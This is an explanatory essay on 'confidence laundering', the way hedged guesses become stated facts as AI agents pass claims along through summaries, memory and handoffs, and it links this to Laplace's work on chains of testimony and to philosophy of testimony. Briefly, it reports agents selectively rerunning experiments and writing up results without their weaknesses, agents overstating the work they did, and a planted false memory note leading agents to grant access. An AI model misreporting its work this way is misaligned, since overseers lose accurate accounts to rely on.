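# Confidence Laundering in Chains of AI Agents

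## How AI agents pass claims to one another

Confidence laundering is a failure in which a guess comes to sound like an established fact as AI systems relay it to one another, though nobody has gathered new evidence for it. It can happen even when every system works roughly as its builders intended, because each one works from text that another wrote and rarely has the evidence behind that text.

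### Agents, tools and handoffs

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, usually with tools. In June 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defined agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model), a definition the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a search engine, a database query or a command that opens a file. In a tool call, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding software runs the program and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. The loop repeats until the model writes a final answer.

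*Context Compaction Theory* (2026), which examines OpenAI's coding agent Codex, finds the same core loop in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and most other popular agents. Tool calls are no longer confined to these products. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's data for a week in June 2026 and found that 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns included at least one tool call.

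A pipeline is a series of agents or tools in which each works on the output of the one before. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a health-insurance system that looks up a patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, always in that order. A handoff occurs when an output passes from one agent, tool or memory store to the next, and each handoff counts as one hop.

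Developers sometimes use "handoff" more narrowly. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses the word only when a specialist agent takes over the conversation, not when a manager agent calls specialists as tools and stays in charge of the reply. Claims pass between agents in both arrangements, so the broad sense is more useful for tracking them.

An agent often passes on only a small part of the information it had. In Claude Code, a main agent can start a subagent, a second agent with its own separate text to read, for a job such as searching through logs. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends this when the logs or search results would otherwise flood the main conversation. Anthropic explains in a companion guide that the subagent's tool calls and their results stay with the subagent, and only its final message goes back to the main agent. So the main agent can't see which files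 the subagent opened or skipped unless the message mentions them. OpenAI also lets developers filter what the receiving agent gets in a handoff, for instance by removing the record of earlier tool calls.

A memory store is a file or database where an agent leaves notes for later sessions. The model retains nothing between sessions, so anything the notes omit is unavailable to the next session unless someone goes back to the original record. Writing to memory is also a handoff, with a delay that may last weeks. Many systems also rewrite past conversations into short stored facts, a process known as memory consolidation.

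### Why the texts get shorter

The outer limit is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The eight models in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how often agents overstate the work they have done, have windows of 500,000 to about a million tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one, so a window that size has room for several long novels.

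Most sessions come nowhere near filling those context windows, but the longest far exceed them. In *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, Rong He (2026) analysed public records of 8,058 sessions with Claude Code and Codex. The median session absorbed 22 tool results in Claude Code and 40 in Codex. The top one per cent of Codex sessions absorbed more than 2,600. At the average size of 4,194 characters per result, that is about eleven million characters, more than any of those windows holds.

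When the window fills, the software compacts it by having a model summarize the session, and the work continues from the summary. Anthropic describes compaction as one of several ways to save room, along with clearing old tool results and moving information into memory. In He's records, the text left after compaction was a median of 15.2% of the original. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of the load that coding agents put on servers, found at least one compaction in 9.7% of sessions, and an average of 3.7 in those sessions.

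Cost matters in short sessions too. At every step the software sends the accumulated text to the model again, so a session's bill grows faster than its length. An estimate by He has total input rising as the 1.39th power of the number of rounds, so doubling the rounds takes about 2.6 times as much input. A developer may also give simple subtasks to a small, cheap model and hard reasoning to a stronger one, as a team in Pan and colleagues' study does in a system that helps engineers sort incidents. The stronger model may then have only the weaker model's account of the raw material.

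Lack of room seems to explain less of this shortening than one might expect. He tested whether agents start subagents because their context windows are filling up, and found that a doubling of the accumulated text multiplied the odds of a first delegation at that moment by 0.969, a slight decrease. Agents that delegated mostly did so early in the session. This is evidence against a strong response to a filling window, though it doesn't rule out a weaker one. Shortening looks more like a habit in how people build these systems than a response to running out of room.

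In a separate set of research sessions, He checked which results from 16,082 web searches the agent mentioned in its next turn. Except in the smallest batches, the agent mentioned about a third of the results, however many the search had returned. When a search returned only one result, the agent mentioned it 57% of the time. Some of the omitted results were surely of no use for the task, so these figures overstate the loss. They also don't measure whether the agent kept a result's qualifications, which is what matters for confidence laundering, since a finding can survive every handoff without the words that marked it as a guess.

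### Hedges, certainty and calibration

Hedges are words or phrases that make a claim sound less certain, such as "may", "probably", "reportedly" and "we have not confirmed this". Expressed certainty is how sure a claim sounds. "The bridge is closed" has higher expressed certainty than "the bridge may be closed" because it has no hedge.

Warranted confidence is how sure a reader can justifiably be, given the available evidence. Someone who has seen one car turn around in front of a bridge has only weak evidence that the bridge is closed, and writing "the bridge is closed" instead of "the bridge may be closed" doesn't make that evidence stronger.

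Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the claims prove true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days for which she gave a 70% chance. Because calibration is a property of a track record, it can't be judged from a single claim. The reader at the end of a chain can still be misled even if the first source is well calibrated. If the forecaster's assistant shortens "a 70% chance of rain tomorrow" to "rain tomorrow", the listener doesn't learn that the forecaster was unsure.

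The survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also separates calibrating an uncertainty signal, and communicating it to a person, from what happens as the signal passes between components. In an invented example from the survey, the uncertainty reaches the user. An employee asks an AI assistant whether a contractor can have an exception for a laptop purchase. The policy passages that the system retrieves are about employees and hardly mention contractors. The system records this gap in a form that its other components can use, and it warns the employee that the coverage looks incomplete and that a person should review the case.

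That example depends on the software having a place to record the gap. Xia and colleagues argue that human oversight further along cannot restore a signal lost between two technical components. A reviewer could still check the original logs, if the company kept them, but would need a reason to do so, which the lost signal would have provided.

### A constructed example: the outage

The following case is invented. An online service fails shortly after 14:02. The company that runs it uses a pipeline in which one agent reads logs, a second summarises the findings, a memory store keeps a short note, and a repair agent works from the note.

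| Step | Received | Wrote or did | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent | The application logs and a list of recent changes | "The outage may have been caused by the 14:02 configuration change; database logs not checked" | The log entries themselves |
| Summarising agent | The log-reading agent's sentence | "Probably caused by the configuration change" | The time of the change; the unread database logs; the weaker word "may" |
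| Memory note | The summary | "Cause: configuration change" | "Probably"; any trace of who concluded this, and from what |
| Repair agent | The note | Reverted the change | Any check of the cause |

All the evidence is in the first row. Nobody opened another log afterwards, so the repair agent should be exactly as confident as a reader of the first sentence. But the agents described the claim as possible, then probable, then settled.

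The log-reading agent did its job well. It hedged its claim and said which logs it had not checked. The note omits both details, and losing the second is arguably worse. "May" would have given the repair agent a reason to be careful, but "database logs not checked" would have shown it where to look before it changed anything. Each rewrite is also hard to fault by itself, since "probably" is only a little stronger than "may" and a short label followed by a colon is a normal way to write a record.

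The last step differs in kind from the others because a revert can't be hedged. If the database was at fault, the outage continues, the service loses whatever the configuration change was meant to achieve, and an engineer who consults the memory store next month will find the wrong cause recorded. If the configuration change was at fault, the revert works, but the pipeline is no more trustworthy. The log-reading agent never looked at the evidence that could distinguish the two cases, so it would have written the same note in either.

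### How common such systems are

Agents are widespread in late 2026, but chains of them are harder to count. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey published in August by the consultancy McKinsey, reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The survey covered agents in general, not chains specifically. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week, but they run those agents side by side rather than in chains.

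The closest thing to a direct count comes from a paper by He. Of 7,244 coding sessions with at least one tool call, 563 (7.8%) started a subagent. About three quarters of the rounds that started any subagents started exactly one, and no subagent in the data started another. The paper does not date the sessions, so the 7.8% figure may well be low for the end of 2026.

It also hides large differences between models. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* asked agents to review large collections of files, with prompts that neither requested nor forbade subagents. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 delegated in 74 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 61, while Claude Opus 5 never did. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) finds that coding agents generally start more subagents on harder problems. Long chains do exist in business software, where developers lay out the steps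 in advance. Pan and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 systems between April and November 2025. Sixteen of the systems followed a fixed workflow, and the study mentions pipelines with more than 20 subtasks.

The repair agent in the outage example acts alone, which is the example's least typical feature by the standards of 2025. Pan and colleagues studied one incident system whose agent writes bug reports for engineers and cannot modify the running service, and another whose agent recommends a fix that an engineer then carries out. Of the 60 deployed systems whose developers answered a survey question about human intervention, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

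That restraint may be loosening, though the evidence is mixed. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports that 56% of respondents in an August 2026 survey of organisations using autonomous agents said they already let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year. The figure had been 75% a month earlier.

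## What counts as confidence laundering

Confidence laundering has occurred when three conditions hold together:

1. The claim survives the relay, so the receiver gets recognisably the claim that the sender made.
2. Its certainty rises, either in how the claim sounds or in how sure the receiver takes it to be.
3. Nobody has added evidence that supports the rise.

The outage example meets all three because the memory note repeats the log-reading agent's claim without its "may", and no agent opened another log in between.

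An automatic test of whether a claim has survived can fail because of the hedge. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts an agent's output as equivalent to the original claim when each text probably entails the other, meaning that if one is true the other must be. Taken literally, such a test would reject the clearest cases of laundering. "The change caused the outage" entails "the change may have caused the outage", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the test would count the two sentences as different claims. A tester has to remove the hedges before comparing the claims.

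*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores each text's expressed certainty from 0 to 1 and counts a rise when the rewrite scores higher than the original. When 129 people judged which of two texts sounded more certain, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A step from "may" to "might well" is therefore weak evidence of laundering, much weaker than a step from "may" to "is".

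*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) offers a strict standard for the evidence condition. A step strengthens the support for a claim only if it adds new observations or new rules of inference independently shown to be correct, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. Under this standard, arguing the same claim better does not strengthen its support.

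That may be too strict in one respect. A summarising agent might have learned in training that a particular setting often crashes this kind of server, something the log-reading agent had missed. If true, that is a reason to raise the odds. But nobody can check a reason the agent doesn't state, so it seems sensible to count such knowledge as new evidence only when the agent writes it down.

### Wording and uptake

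More certain wording doesn't always make the receiver believe a claim more, and a receiver can treat a claim as settled even when its wording hasn't changed. Kwon (2026) found both in *Manufactured Confidence*. Kwon gave agents a stored note that falsely described a user called Alice as an administrator, then had them decide whether to grant Alice's requests for access. On most of the five models, agents wrongly granted access about as often when the note included the word "reportedly" as when it stated the claim flatly.

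In another test, the agents could also consult a staff directory, which Kwon had made reliable. Even a flatly worded note then did no harm, because the agents followed the directory.

Kwon therefore measures the two separately. The "laundering rate" is how often memory software rewrites a hedged claim as a confident, free-standing fact, and a second rate is how often the agent then grants access it should refuse. Readers of a study that reports only one of these rates still don't know the other.

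A false note does immediate damage when an agent accepts it. Its wording matters even if the first reader ignores it, because other agents can read it later. An agent that has a directory to check will ignore the note, but a month later an agent without one may open it and believe it.

### Earlier definitions

The term is older than the research on laundering in chains of agents. *The Epistemic Suite* (Kelly, 2025) uses "confidence laundering" for any case in which uncertainty passes as confident knowledge. The Suite is a set of twenty diagnostic "lenses" that a person asks a language model to apply to a text. One of them, the Confidence Laundering Detector, checks for categorical statements, missing hedges, an authoritative tone and absent or irrelevant sources. Kelly's example is an assistant that tells someone what "the patient will experience" when the evidence supports only a probability.

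Kelly's definition does not require that a claim be passed along or that an earlier, more careful version of it exist, so it includes the ordinary overconfidence of a chatbot answering a single question. It fits a bare database entry less well, because the entry has hardly any tone to examine.

Romanchuk and Bondar cite Kelly's paper as raising similar concerns, but they define something more specific, which they call semantic laundering. It occurs when a weakly supported proposition passes through a boundary, such as a tool call or another model, and a strongly supported one comes out, though no step in between added observations or validated rules. Taken literally, this definition can't be met, because they measure support by the observations and rules behind a proposition, and a step that adds neither can't strengthen it. The definition works if "strong" means the status the software assigns,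 which is how they use the word in their examples.

On that reading, the wording of a claim may stay the same, because the increase in confidence comes from how the system classifies it. A summary that sounds far too confident is not confidence laundering if the software still records it as one model's opinion.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Kelly's term for a failure closer to Romanchuk and Bondar's, though its reference list includes neither paper. It defines confidence laundering as packaging a fragile decision as a clean output, such as a tool call or a database field, which makes the next component more likely to over-trust it. A decision is fragile if, for instance, the model was almost evenly split between two options. The resulting tool call can be identical to one from a model that clearly favoured one option. This definition includes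 cases where the agent never put its doubt into words, which a comparison of texts would miss.

It is less clear how Shi and colleagues would classify a case where a model settles firmly on an answer from weak evidence. They list weak evidence among the things a clean output hides, but they propose to pass on a signal taken from the model's internal state, which might show little doubt in this case.

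The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a broader category, "safety attribute laundering", in which a stored item loses the record of its origin and then appears to have a stronger role than that origin warrants. For example, a user's preference can come to look like an authorised policy. The survey distinguishes removing an attribution, promoting a claim's status and broadening its scope. Only promoting a claim's status is confidence laundering. Removing the attribution often makes that promotion easier, while broadening the scope changes the claim itself.

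The definitions give different verdicts even on simple cases. The diagnosis in the table is based on one of Romanchuk and Bondar's examples.

| Case | Kelly | Romanchuk and Bondar | Shi and colleagues | The three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot states its own guess to a user as fact | Yes | No | No | No |
| A summarising agent drops "may" from another agent's finding | Yes | Only if the system then gives the finding a higher status | Yes | Yes |
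| A model thinks a diagnosis 65% likely, and the software stores it as an observation | Only if the stored text omits the 65% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent chooses a search query by a narrow margin and sends it | No | No | Yes | No |

The search query fails the three conditions because it makes no claim. A command to revert a change, by contrast, makes sense only if somebody believes the change is at fault, so issuing it shows the receiver's certainty.

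### Neighbouring failures

Hallucination is the production of false or invented content. Laundering needs no new content and, as Romanchuk and Bondar point out, can happen to a true claim. Both can occur in one chain. If the log-reading agent had invented the 14:02 change and reported it with "may", that would be a hallucination, and the later loss of "may" would be laundering. A developer would catch the hallucination by comparing the claim with the logs, and the laundering by comparing two versions of the claim.

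Poor calibration can be detected only from a track record. Laundering can be detected in a single claim, even before anyone has established whether the claim is true, if both versions of it and a record of the work done between them still exist.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answers to a user's beliefs rather than to the evidence. It can cause laundering, for example when a manager has already blamed the configuration change and the summarising agent drops "may" to agree. But laundering can happen when there is no one to please. Sycophancy can also lower certainty, as when a model adds doubts to a sound finding because the user dislikes it.

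A rise in certainty is harder to tell apart from a change of meaning. One radiology report in Belem and colleagues' data listed a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. A model's paraphrase gave the disease as the explanation. This is a rise in certainty, because the claim is the same and only the hedge is gone. Rewriting "the outage began after the change" as "the change caused the outage" alters the meaning, because the original gives only the order of events and the rewrite adds a new, stronger claim about cause. That may do as much harm, but adding a hedge wouldn't restore the original meaning. Belem and colleagues validated their certainty scale only for pairs of texts that make the same underlying claim, so anyone who uses it more widely risks confusing the two kinds of change.

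### Hard cases

Suppose the summarising agent opens the database logs, finds nothing wrong and writes "caused by the configuration change". This is not laundering, because the agent has added an observation that bears on the question. A careless agent would have written the same sentence without opening the logs, so distinguishing the two cases requires a record of what the agent did.

The check also has to be able to find something new. In a footnote on double-counting, *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. An agent that rereads the sentence it received does much the same. In an intermediate case, an agent makes a real but slight check that justifies "probably", but it writes "is". It has overstated its own evidence, which is a different fault from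 passing on someone else's guess as a fact.

Confidence laundering can occur even when the claim turns out to be true, because a lucky outcome doesn't change how much confidence was warranted at the time. A test that scores only the final answer will count such a case as a success.

Boilerplate hedges are harder to classify because some agents attach "may" to everything, including claims they have checked thoroughly. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about probabilities: a constant forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still give no clue to which predictions are more likely to be correct. If the agent would have kept the hedge even after a thorough check, the hedge was never about this claim, and dropping it isn't laundering. But one sentence is rarely enough to tell whether "may" is a habit, so an agent that doesn't know the sender's habits should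 keep the word.

The overstatement can come at the very start of a chain. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested whether agents could invent a training technique to match a recent human one that they had never seen. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both struggled, and both repeated near-identical training runs, which makes it more likely that a useless method will look good by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye judged that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out how unhelpful or unoriginal the methods were.

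Kelly's definition would cover these write-ups, but the three conditions don't if the write-up is the first version anyone else receives. A second agent could repeat its conclusion word for word, and the chain would end in a false belief even though confidence never rose along the way. Preserving hedges wouldn't help, because the write-up has too few of them, so the check has to include the experiments themselves.

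Fable 5's passing mention of the reruns resembles another hard case, in which an agent moves a caveat into a footnote. If the next agent receives the whole document, the claim is worded no more confidently than before, and the outcome depends on whether that agent takes the footnote into account. If the software passes on only the headline result, the handoff removes the caveat, and this is clearly laundering. The agent that wrote the footnote may only have put the caveat in a bad place.

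A guess stored in a database can lose its doubt through the choice of field name, as when "suspected cause: configuration change" becomes "cause: configuration change." The next program will probably use the bare entry as it would any other fact, and Shi and colleagues observe that a structured field "appears validated" simply because it is well formed. So this counts as a rise in uptake, even if one thinks a bare entry asserts nothing and so can't sound certain. A developer can prevent the loss by adding another field for how well supported the claim is.

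### The objection that this is only miscalibration

A sceptic could say that confidence laundering is a new name for an old problem, miscalibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how a miscalibrated component in an agent pipeline passes its overconfident mistakes directly into later steps. On this view, a summarising agent that turns "may" into "is" is an overconfident component, and developers should retrain or replace it.

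That is a fair description of the summarising agent, but it doesn't cover chains in which every agent represents its own input fairly. In an invented variation on the outage, the log-reading agent's notes name the right cause 70% of the time. Three other agents read only its note, and each reports that the configuration change is 70% likely to be the cause. A coordinating agent accurately writes that three agents each put the chance at 70%. The repair agent has to turn this into a single probability.

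All three reports rest on one note, so the right answer is still 70%. If they were independent, and the change had a 50% chance of being the cause beforehand, each report would multiply the odds by 7/3, for combined odds of about 12.7 to 1, or 93%.

All three agents in this chain meet the ordinary standard of calibration, which *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies to each agent in a sequence. The problem arises only when someone combines their reports. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026) finds that calibration research has mostly focused on individual judgments, even in work on several agents.

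The repair agent's input doesn't show that the reports share a source, which weakens the sceptic's remaining case for blaming it for multiplying the odds. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows that, in general, no method using only the reports can tell copies of one finding from independent findings that agree. An agent that always assumed copying would throw away real corroboration.

Bara also tested the effect with more than 20,000 language-model calls on synthetic documents, using a simple method that combined reports as if they were independent. As the number of reports drawn from one piece of evidence rose from 1 to 32, the share of cases in which the method's stated range contained the true value fell from 94.0% to 26.3%. When Bara held the number of reports fixed and increased the number of separate sources to 16, the problem disappeared.

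The same thing can happen in research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that writes ten papers, each giving evidence that the agent's successor isn't scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). Even if every paper is correct, the ten together could justify much less confidence than they seem to if they all rely on the same assumption.

Laundering can even improve calibration. Suppose a log-reading agent writes "may" about causes that prove right 95% of the time. If a summarising agent deletes every hedge, its flat statements are also right 95% of the time, so the stated confidence matches the accuracy better than "may" did. If it deleted the hedges based on the log-reading agent's record, that record justified the deletion. If it deletes hedges regardless of the source, the better match is luck. If the company switched to a log-reading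 agent whose "may" statements were right half the time, the same summarising agent would state those guesses as facts too.

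## How much a relayed claim is worth

In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, John Locke argued that testimony gets weaker with each step away from its source. A credible man's report of what he knows is good proof, another man's report of that report is weaker, and a third man's is weaker still. Locke compared this to a rule in English courts, which accepted an attested copy of a record but not a copy of a copy. He also argued that a claim first made on slight grounds is no better founded after people have repeated it for centuries.

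Locke gave no rate for this decline. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked one out more than a century later.

### Chains of witnesses

In *On the Probability of Testimonies*, a chapter from the 1820 edition of his treatise on probability, Laplace imagined someone drawing a numbered ticket from an urn. A witness tells the number to a second person, who tells a third, and so on. Each person either repeats the number they heard or names a different one at random. With only two tickets, this is the same as relaying a yes-or-no claim, such as whether the configuration change caused the outage.

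Let r be the probability that an agent relays the claim correctly; otherwise it reverses it. Let m(n) be the probability that the report after n hops matches the first report. The next report can match in two ways: the current report matches and the next agent repeats it, or the current report is wrong and the next agent happens to reverse it back. So

m(n+1) = r × m(n) + (1 − r) × (1 − m(n))

Subtracting ½ from both sides and rearranging gives

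m(n+1) − ½ = (2r − 1) × (m(n) − ½)

Each hop therefore multiplies the margin over a coin toss by 2r − 1. Before any hops the match is certain, so the margin starts at ½, and

m(n) = (1 + (2r − 1)ⁿ) / 2

With r = 0.95 and five hops, (2r − 1)ⁿ is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the last report matches the first with probability 0.80. (The chance that no agent makes an error at all is slightly lower, 0.77, because two reversals can cancel out.)

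The first source can also be wrong, and Laplace's formula treats it as one more link with its own factor. For a source that is right 70% of the time, that factor is 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. If the claim was as likely to be true as false beforehand, warranted confidence after five hops is (1 + 0.4 × 0.59) / 2, or about 0.62.

The table gives results for other chains, again with a first source that is right 70% of the time and even prior odds.

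| Reliability per hop | Last report matches first, 5 hops | Same, 20 hops | Warranted confidence, 5 hops | Same, 20 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* gives an example in which twenty witnesses pass on a story, each reliable nine times in ten, and the probability that it is true falls below one eighth. That figure is 0.9 to the twentieth power, which is right if the story is about which number was drawn from an urn with so many tickets that a later mistake almost never restores the true number. For a yes-or-no claim with even prior odds, the same chain ends at about 0.51. In both cases, a very long chain returns the claim to the probability it had before anyone spoke, but no lower.

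That starting probability matters a great deal when the claim is about something rare. In another of Laplace's examples, a witness reports a white ball from an urn that contains one white ball and many black ones. If there are 99 black balls and the witness is right nine times in ten, the chance that the ball was white is about 8%. After five more hops at 0.95, it is under 3%. Much the same reasoning applies to an agent that reports a rare kind of security breach.

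Errors may also favor one answer. Suppose each agent always relays "yes" correctly but changes "no" to "yes" one time in ten. If the first report is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", the last report matches it 80% of the time after five hops. But a final "no" always matches the first report, while a final "yes" matches it only 71% of the time. Agents whose job is to find a cause could plausibly err toward "yes".

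The chain formula covers only errors that reverse a claim, whereas in confidence laundering the claim itself stays the same. Reversals are a separate problem, and they further widen the gap between how certain a claim sounds and how much it is worth.

### The data processing inequality

Information theory has a more general result, the data processing inequality. Let W be the state of the world, X the first report and Y a later report whose writer had only X to go on. In symbols, W → X → Y. Then

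I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, a reader can't learn more about the world from the later report than from the first. This holds even if the errors are lopsided, as long as the writer of Y had no other access to W.

In the five-hop example, warranted confidence fell only from 0.70 to 0.62, but the information in the claim fell from about 0.12 bits to about 0.04, a loss of about two thirds.

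The inequality is about averages, but a similar limit applies to each message. The confidence a message warrants is a weighted average of the confidence warranted by each report that could have led to it. Suppose a summarising agent writes "caused by the configuration change" both when the log-reading agent was 95% sure and when it was 60% sure, and the two cases are equally common. If those percentages are well calibrated, the sentence warrants 77.5% confidence. A reader who knows the agent's habit can use that figure and be right on average, but she will be too confident in the 60% cases and not confident enough in the 95% cases.

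An agent can sometimes shorten a message without losing information the receiver needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) uses the term "sufficiency" for a message format that preserves everything needed for a joint prediction. In its monitoring example, each agent reads a different sensor, and the sensors' errors are independent once the true state is fixed. The receiver can then calculate the exact joint probability even if each agent sends only a probability. In a case like this, the log-reading agent could leave out the log entries without loss if it sent a probability instead of "may".

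The inequality is limited because it assumes a perfect reader. A repair agent that can't fit ten thousand log lines into its context window may learn a lot from an accurate one-sentence summary, even though the summary adds no information to the logs. Similarly, a mathematical proof adds nothing to its axioms in this sense, but it can justify much more confidence in the conclusion. This is why Romanchuk and Bondar's standard accepts verified derivations as well as new observations.

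### Double counting

When a claim reaches the reader by several routes, the reader may count the same evidence more than once.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a report supports a claim. A ratio of 3 means the report is three times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false. To update on the report, a reader multiplies the prior odds by the ratio, so even odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If the same report then arrives through another agent, the probability should stay at 75%, but a reader who multiplies by 3 again gets 9 to 1, or 90%.

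If two independent witnesses, each truthful 75% of the time, both attested a fact with even prior odds, 90% confidence in it would be correct. Laplace gives the probability as p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the probability that each witness tells the truth.

Agreement is even more persuasive when there are many possible answers. If two independent witnesses, each truthful 75% of the time, name the same ticket out of a hundred, they have about a 99.9% chance of being right, because two liars would rarely pick the same wrong number. Laplace adds that the probability is much lower if the witnesses could hear one another. So the same unusual diagnosis from several agents is strong evidence if they worked separately, but may be very weak evidence otherwise.

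One radar station sends its estimate of an aircraft's position to another, which combines it with its own estimate and sends the result back. If the first station treats the result as new evidence, it counts its own reading twice. Engineers who combine readings from several sensors call this problem "data incest". After a few rounds, both stations can report a very precise position although neither has taken another reading. Circular citation, where two documents cite each other as support, works the same way.

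For independent estimates, the standard method is to add their precisions, where precision is one divided by the variance. Two estimates with a variance of 4 square metres then combine into one with a variance of 2. If the stations know what evidence they share, they can subtract it before adding. If they don't know, they can use covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997. It takes a weighted average of the precisions instead of their sum:

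P⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹, with ω between 0 and 1

A and B are the covariance matrices of the two estimates (variance extended to several dimensions), and P is that of the combined estimate. Combining two estimates that each have a variance of 4 now gives a variance of 4, so a copy adds nothing. Combining estimates can still help when they have different strengths, for instance when one station is accurate from east to west and the other from north to south.

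For a yes-or-no claim, the equivalent is to average the log odds instead of adding the evidence. In the earlier example, where three agents each reported 70% after reading one note, this correctly gives 70%. But it would also give 70% if the three had read separate logs, when the right answer is 93%. This error comes from not knowing where the reports came from, and Bara's result means that no better formula can avoid it using the reports alone.

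Covariance intersection also relies on its inputs not being overconfident. If neither original estimate is overconfident, the combined estimate won't be either. But if an agent has already turned 70% into "definitely", averaging won't restore the lost uncertainty.

### Goldman and his critics

Philosophers have discussed the same problem as a question about trusting experts. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice should side with the larger group of experts. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Counting the followers as additional evidence would be a mistake, even though each is just as reliable as the guru.

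Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios. Let X be the fact that the guru believes a claim H, and Y the fact that a follower believes it. The ratio for the two beliefs together is

[P(X given H) / P(X given not-H)] × [P(Y given X and H) / P(Y given X and not-H)]

The left-hand bracket is what the guru's belief is worth alone, and the right-hand bracket is what the follower adds. A blind follower always agrees with the guru, so both probabilities in the right-hand bracket are 1, and the follower adds nothing.

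A follower who adopts only 80% of the guru's beliefs, or 40%, also adds no evidence if the rate is the same for true and false ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". An agent that randomly drops one finding in five for lack of room is another example. As Alexandra (2014) explains in a review, treating a reflector's retelling as a further reason to believe the claim means counting the same evidence twice.

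A follower's agreement with a guru adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when the guru's claim is true than when it is false. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The follower might have his own access to the facts, as another eyewitness would, or he might hear the guru's reasons and look for flaws the guru missed.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle that dependent opinions add nothing. He argues that Goldman's proof needs an illegitimate assumption and that the examples are unconvincing, and he gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. According to a review of his later book, *What to Believe Now*, he concludes that the existence of a rumour is generally evidence that it is true, because people who pass on rumours often know something about the subject, can judge whether a story is plausible, and may keep quiet about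 an implausible one to protect their credibility.

Coady's point seems to fit Goldman's formula quite well, at least for rumours. If tellers screen out implausible stories, and the plausible ones are more often true, then the tellers are discriminating and the right-hand bracket is above 1. How often people do this is still disputed.

Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades, which shows that even careful reasoners can stop adding evidence. Suppose people choose between yes and no in turn, and each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. The first two follow their clues and say yes. The third has a clue pointing to no, but two clues outweigh one, so she also says yes. Everyone after her is in the same position. A hundred people may agree, but their agreement is no stronger evidence than the first two clues, which make yes about 84% likely if the prior odds are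 even.

Jennifer Lackey's 2013 objection is about how a person depends on a source. Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) explains it with a logic exam in which Anna gives one answer, Beth gives another, and Chad copies Beth. If Chad double-checked Beth's answer, his agreement adds some support. If he only checked that Beth was good at logic, it still adds a little, because it is evidence that Beth is reliable. If he copied blindly, Lackey agrees that it adds nothing, but she thinks this is because he formed his belief irrationally and so isn't Beth's equal. She therefore sees no need for a special rule about dependence.

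Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational. Dawn judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, and millions of other people judge it by their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn says a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker should think the two sexes equally likely, because once she knows what one strut-watcher thinks, she can predict what all the others will say. On Barnett's account, an opinion adds nothing if it could be predicted with certainty from the opinions already counted.

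This seems the most useful version for AI, since it applies even when agents never communicate. A thousand copies of one model that read the same log are a lot like the strut-watchers. Their answers vary from run to run, so another copy can reveal a careless mistake, but not one that every copy makes.

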